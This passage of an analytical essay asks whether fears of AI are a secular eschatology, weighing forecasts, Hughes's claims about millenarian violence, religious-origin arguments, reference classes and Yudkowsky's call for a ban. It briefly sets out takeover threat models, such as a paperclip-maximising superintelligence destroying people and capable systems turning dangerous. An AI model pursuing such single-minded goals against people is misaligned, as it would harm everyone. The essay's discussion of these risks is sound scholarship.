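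AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test, using a later version of the same database. If the law held, older forecasters would expect AI much sooner than younger ones, because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and predicted time to AI was -0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts sensibly adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, but moving a mind into a computer might. Wishful thinking could therefore still affect predictions about mind uploading, so Maes may have been right about her colleagues.

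Forecasts have since moved much closer. In the 2010s, the median AI researcher expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, in the second half of this century, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists dates from leading figures, including 2026–2027 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 2028–2030 from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Amodei was in his early forties and Hinton in his late seventies, so on Maes's theory Amodei should have named a date decades after Hinton's. Hinton has also warned loudly about the dangers of AI, which makes it hard to attribute his early date to hope.

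Two famous people are too few to generalize from. But the general shift is hard to explain Kelly's way, because forecasters' dates moved decades earlier while the forecasters aged only a few years. The shift also makes his law much less useful, since a prediction of AGI within five years will fall within almost any adult's lifetime, whatever the reason for choosing that date.

### Does naming a villain lead to violence?

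Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and maimed 23 with bombs sent to people whose work he thought threatened human nature. Hughes predicts that "we can expect similar violence in the future" whenever millenarians give particular scientists, politicians, firms or agencies a special role in their story of the end. He reasons that if the future of humanity is at stake, believers will think they have to sweep their enemies aside. His other examples include the Oklahoma City bombing and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

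He chose these examples because they were violent, so they cannot show how often such beliefs lead to violence. One counterexample is the Seventh-day Adventists, whom he mentions in the same chapter as a successful movement that grew out of failed predictions of the Second Coming. Adventists have traditionally given the papacy a special role by identifying it with a beast in the Book of Revelation, but they have not turned to violence against it.

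Hughes returned to the prediction in 2012. A loose alliance of anarchist groups had claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear-engineering executive in Italy and trying to bomb nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland. In their manifesto, the groups warned of mind control and of runaway "gray goo" that would destroy the Earth, and they listed dozens of targets, including the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make AI safe. These attacks came after the 2008 chapter and fit its prediction well. Hughes now thought that religious and secular apocalyptics, especially on the far right, would probably also begin to target transhumanists and people who looked forward to the Singularity.

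Hughes was puzzled that so few of the people who feared a disaster from AI had done more than give a little money to research on safe AI. He suggested that this was because they had not grown up with guns or served in the armed forces, saw the computer as their tool for changing the world, and rarely lived near anyone who shared their views. This substantially changes his 2008 theory, in which a story with a villain seemed to be enough to make believers act. In the 2012 version, they also needed weapons, comrades and a willingness to use force.

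The number of peaceful believers supports the later version. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. These respondents can name the firms developing AI, and some presumably work for them. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, 47 per cent of Americans believed in a final conflict between good and evil. If beliefs like these usually led to violence, attacks on laboratories would be common.

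An attack on an AI company or its staff would be weak evidence for Hughes until the police or a court had established the motive, because people also attack companies over lost jobs or private grudges. An attacker may also talk about the end of the world without having chosen the target for that reason. Even a clear case would show only that such violence happens, not that naming a villain makes it more likely. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who blame a particular firm with people who are just as frightened but blame nobody.

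## Judging the charge that concern about AI is secular eschatology

A secular eschatology is a non-religious expectation that supposedly keeps the structure of a religious doctrine about the end of the world. Critics have applied this idea to hopes and fears about AI since at least 2007, and Hughes has also done so.

### Why did Hughes call Yudkowsky messianic?

In a 2012 article in *Zygon*, Hughes wrote that his 2008 chapter had treated Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as the "messianic" version of belief in the Singularity. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wanted to build a "Friendly AI", a superhuman machine that would reliably care about people. Hughes called this a "semi-monastic endeavor" to build a literal deus ex machina, and a form of magical thinking.

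He had made a similar criticism in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. In the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he discusses the institute's Friendly AI project by name. He then gives an example of magical thinking, the belief that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab will solve all the world's problems.

The talk is more sympathetic than the "messianic" label suggests. Hughes called Friendly AI "a good project" and told the audience that artificial general intelligence was likely and probably very dangerous. He doubted that friendliness would last, because a machine might edit its own motives. He therefore wanted other protections, such as an international system for detecting rogue programs. He admitted that he had believed in thinking machines since he was about twelve, "for not entirely rational reasons".

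According to the notes to *Live from Cambridge*, a podcast episode Hughes recorded with his co-host, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, before an audience in May 2026, Hughes still takes catastrophic outcomes from AI seriously, even if the machines are not conscious and have no agency in any rich sense. Eisikovits worries more about people losing what makes them distinctively human. Hughes also objects to one popular version of the charge. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), he discussed what is wrong with "TESCREAL", an acronym that critics use to group transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements into a single ideology.

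### Does the idea descend from religion?

People who call concern about AI a religion may mean that it descends from one, that similar predictions have always failed, or that the believers behave like a sect. Hughes makes the last accusation, and seems to be the only one of these critics to draw on his 2008 chapter.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that apocalyptic ideas about AI descend from Jewish and Christian ones. He had published a version of this argument by early 2008, before Hughes's chapter appeared. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, starts with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from a world in which good people suffered. They expected God to defeat evil soon, establish a pure kingdom and give the faithful glorified bodies. He sees a similar alienation in Moravec and Kurzweil, whose complaint is that bodies learn slowly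 and then die. They expect technology to overcome these limits soon, so that people can live for ever as software, and even to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, interprets the Singularity as a modern myth that updates older ideas of salvation. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, cites Geraci and extends the comparison to fears of superintelligence. Thelot likens these fears to the story of Gog and Magog, whose arrival, in Jewish thought, is the crisis that leads to messianic redemption.

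Geraci has better evidence than the resemblance alone, because he compares the West with Japan. Shinto allows spiritual power to exist in manufactured objects, and when robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Japanese writers on robots had less reason to tell a story about escaping from matter. Japan and the West differ in many ways besides religion, so the comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that religion affects which stories about machines become popular.

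Evidence of religious influence doesn't show whether the stories are true, and Geraci doesn't claim that it does. He thinks the promises deserve study "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding. His main targets, including Moravec and Kurzweil, are optimists who think the great change is inevitable and will be good. Yudkowsky thinks it would kill everyone and that people should prevent it. Evidence that Christian hopes of resurrection influenced the optimists does little to explain Yudkowsky's fear and even less to refute it.

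In *Superlative Summary* (2007), an exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, one side called believers in the Singularity religious cultists. The other replied that people use homeopathy and antibiotics for similar motives, so "analysis of substance seems unavoidable". The reply seems right. Motives would matter a great deal if they were the only reason for the belief, but the usual argument for danger doesn't depend on anyone's wish to live for ever. In the version Maisonneuve (2010) described, a superintelligence with the job of making paperclips takes apart everything within reach, including people, because it can use their atoms, and it needn't hate anybody to do so. The argument could fail if machines never become that powerful, or never pursue one goal so single-mindedly, but a historian of religion can't settle either point.

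Defenders of the AI movement can make the same charge against their critics. According to *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, the critics' talk of millenarianism echoes theological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century, so if religious origins discredited an idea, they would discredit the critics' accusation too.

### Two hundred failed prophecies

In 2010 a member of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, writing as taw, argued instead from the track record of similar beliefs. Taw put the Singularity in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. (A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose success rate people use to estimate a new case.) By taw's count, none of these beliefs had come true.

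After a run of failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible estimate than zero. It assumes that the cases are independent, that they share one unknown success rate, and that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 200 failures and no successes, that is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent.

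A 0.5 per cent chance is low, but if the prediction is that everybody dies, it means about 40 million expected deaths. The 0.5 per cent estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends heavily on which cases one counts. The case numbers in this table are invented.

| Reference class | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a new world, each counted separately | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
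| The same predictions, grouped into the movements that made them | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
| Warnings by engineers that their own technology could do great harm | 3 of 10 | 33% |

Grouping the predictions is reasonable, because when a sect announces ten dates and gets them all wrong, its mistakes are hardly independent. But grouping them makes the estimate nine times higher without any new facts about AI.

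Yudkowsky responds to arguments like taw's by saying that past cases are a good guide to a new one only when much the same process produced them all. A student estimating when an essay will be finished should look at when the last few were finished. But preachers who calculated the date of the Second Coming worked from scripture, so their errors are little help in judging a forecast based on how engineers train machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, objects to the popular name for reasoning from past cases, the "outside view". He argues that the term got its good reputation from forecasters who used closely matched cases, and that people now rely on that reputation to support loose analogies.

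Both objections are sound, but the failed prophecies still show how easily people become certain that the end is near. AI researchers are susceptible too, so there is good reason to distrust anyone's feeling of certainty, including Yudkowsky's.

Forecasts of extinction pose a further problem, because nobody could survive to record a correct one. The record will therefore show no successes, however dangerous the world has been. Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is itself evidence that the danger was low. Most of the predictions in taw's class don't have this problem, though, because people would have noticed if Christ had returned or a worldly paradise had arrived.

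Another of taw's reference classes is out of date. It consisted of predictions that rely on technology that is not even remotely here, which taw thought almost never came true. It was reasonable to put thinking machines in that class in 2010. By 2023, according to *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing software and proving new theorems. Forecasters are now arguing about how much further an existing technology will go. Such forecasts have a mixed record, which removes one reason for a very low estimate but doesn't justify a high one.

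### How much should millennial talk lower an estimate?

A critic could drop the reference class and argue more modestly that false alarms attract talk of doom and salvation, so hearing such talk should make us more doubtful. We can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much more doubtful, here with invented figures.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 alarms about new dangers are real, and that millennial talk surrounds 80 per cent of the real alarms and 90 per cent of the false ones. Then 80 real alarms and 810 false ones come with such talk, so the chance that one of these alarms is real is 80/890, or about 9 per cent. Hearing the talk therefore lowers the estimate from 10 per cent by about one percentage point.

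The critic's argument works only if millennial talk is rare around real dangers. If it surrounded only 20 per cent of them, the estimate would fall to 20/830, or about 2.4 per cent. But Hughes thinks that millennial responses to the prospect of catastrophe are inevitable. If so, the talk surrounds every danger, real or false, and hearing it should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. The more a reader is convinced by Hughes that the impulse is universal, the less they can use his chapter to refute any particular fear.

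A critic might do better to look for more specific signs. Perhaps people who warn of real dangers seldom promise that insiders will be saved, or seldom set a new date each time the old one passes. Testing this would require counting how often these signs appear in a fair sample of past alarms.

### Do the believers behave like a sect?

The Singularity Institute gave its critics material. It began as little more than an email list called SL4, for "Shock Level 4", with a few futurist subscribers. Maisonneuve noted that its fellows liked to respond to alarming new scenarios by saying that now they were really beginning to worry. HuffPost's *A Singular Sort of Cult* questioned the institute's finances. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation had given well over $1 million, and the institute was asking the public to fund research towards a friendly AI that would "benefit everyone in society", but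 it was not immediately clear what the money was for. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) accused Yudkowsky of confusing an ordinary human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity".

A group's conduct matters to outsiders who can't follow the technical argument and have to decide whom to trust. Many charities have a charismatic founder, a rich donor and some in-jokes, but if a group drives out doubters, agreement among those who remain is very weak evidence. Outsiders can also ask people who never belonged to the group. A large share of AI researchers surveyed also saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They could be wrong too, but membership of Yudkowsky's mailing list wouldn't explain their error.

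### Yudkowsky's old plan and his new one

Hughes's four biases are more useful for judging what people propose to do, and Yudkowsky's proposals have changed greatly. The institute's early plan has an obvious messianic tendency. A small team would build the machine that saved everybody, and governments and voters would have no important part. The plan also showed some utopian optimism. In 2007 Hughes complained that believers in the Singularity admitted it might end in disaster but still wanted to go "full speed ahead", because they would make sure the machine was friendly.

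The plan was not absurd in principle, because if the first superhuman machine was going to determine everything that came after, whoever built it would have a unique role. But the institute needed some reason to think that it would build that machine first, and other organisations went on to build the leading systems.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence. Arc quotes Soares comparing the situation to a car careering towards a cliff, whose passengers should stop it rather than discuss "gravity risk". A ban needs treaties, inspectors and public support, so the plan is neither fatalist nor messianic. Hughes wanted people to respond to catastrophic risks with this kind of politics, though he might well prefer a milder policy.

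The forecast, however, has become more extreme. In his 2007 talk, Hughes said that worrying about atomic war and working for arms control was not apocalyptic, but that being certain the war would come was. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Their forecast is avertive rather than fatalist, but it still raises the question of what evidence would count against it. If AI systems become steadily more capable without causing a catastrophe, they can say that the danger begins only when machines surpass people. That may be true, but it would mean that very little that happens before then could disprove their forecast.

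They still think, as the critic Émile Torres points out in Arc's account, that a safe superintelligence would be desirable and that a more intelligent, re-engineered humanity might one day be able to build it. These beliefs leave them open to a charge of utopian optimism about the distant future, but hardly affect the case for a ban now.

### Optimists and indispensable laboratories

People who dismiss AI risk as religion rarely put the same questions to the optimists. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, an optimistic letter replying to the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research, calls the proposal ill-advised and points to the people AI already helps. These benefits are good evidence of the harm a pause could do, but poor evidence about whether much more capable machines would be safe, because a system that is helpful while weaker than its users can be dangerous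 once it matches or exceeds their abilities.

Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which Hughes discussed on his podcast (Hughes and Eisikovits 2025, *Machines of Loving Grace*). Amodei described a best case for health, economics and peace rather than predicting it, but he also made a checkable forecast that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Hughes would ask what might slow this down, such as clinical trials, regulators or patients who refuse treatment. Amodei discusses such obstacles, so the charge fits the essay less well than its title suggests.

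Companies that build AI because they fear it are a harder case. Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. This combines a fatalist premise, that nobody can stop the technology, with a messianic conclusion, that the right people must therefore build it. The argument could still be correct, though its conclusion is very convenient for the firm that reaches it. Each company can also point to its rivals as proof that the race will go on without it, so the companies themselves help to make the premise true.

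In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres makes a related complaint that people now frightened of AI helped cause the race to build it. Torres thinks they promoted AGI as a "messianic thing" that would save humanity, billionaires believed them, and companies began to build it. This probably overstates their influence, because companies also stood to make a great deal of money. But Thiel's donations show that the early promises reached at least one billionaire.

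The useful test for a laboratory is what would make it stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This is the opposite of a messianic claim, since OpenAI accepted that someone else might do the job. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify, whereas a law that applied to every company would not leave that decision to the company with the most to lose.
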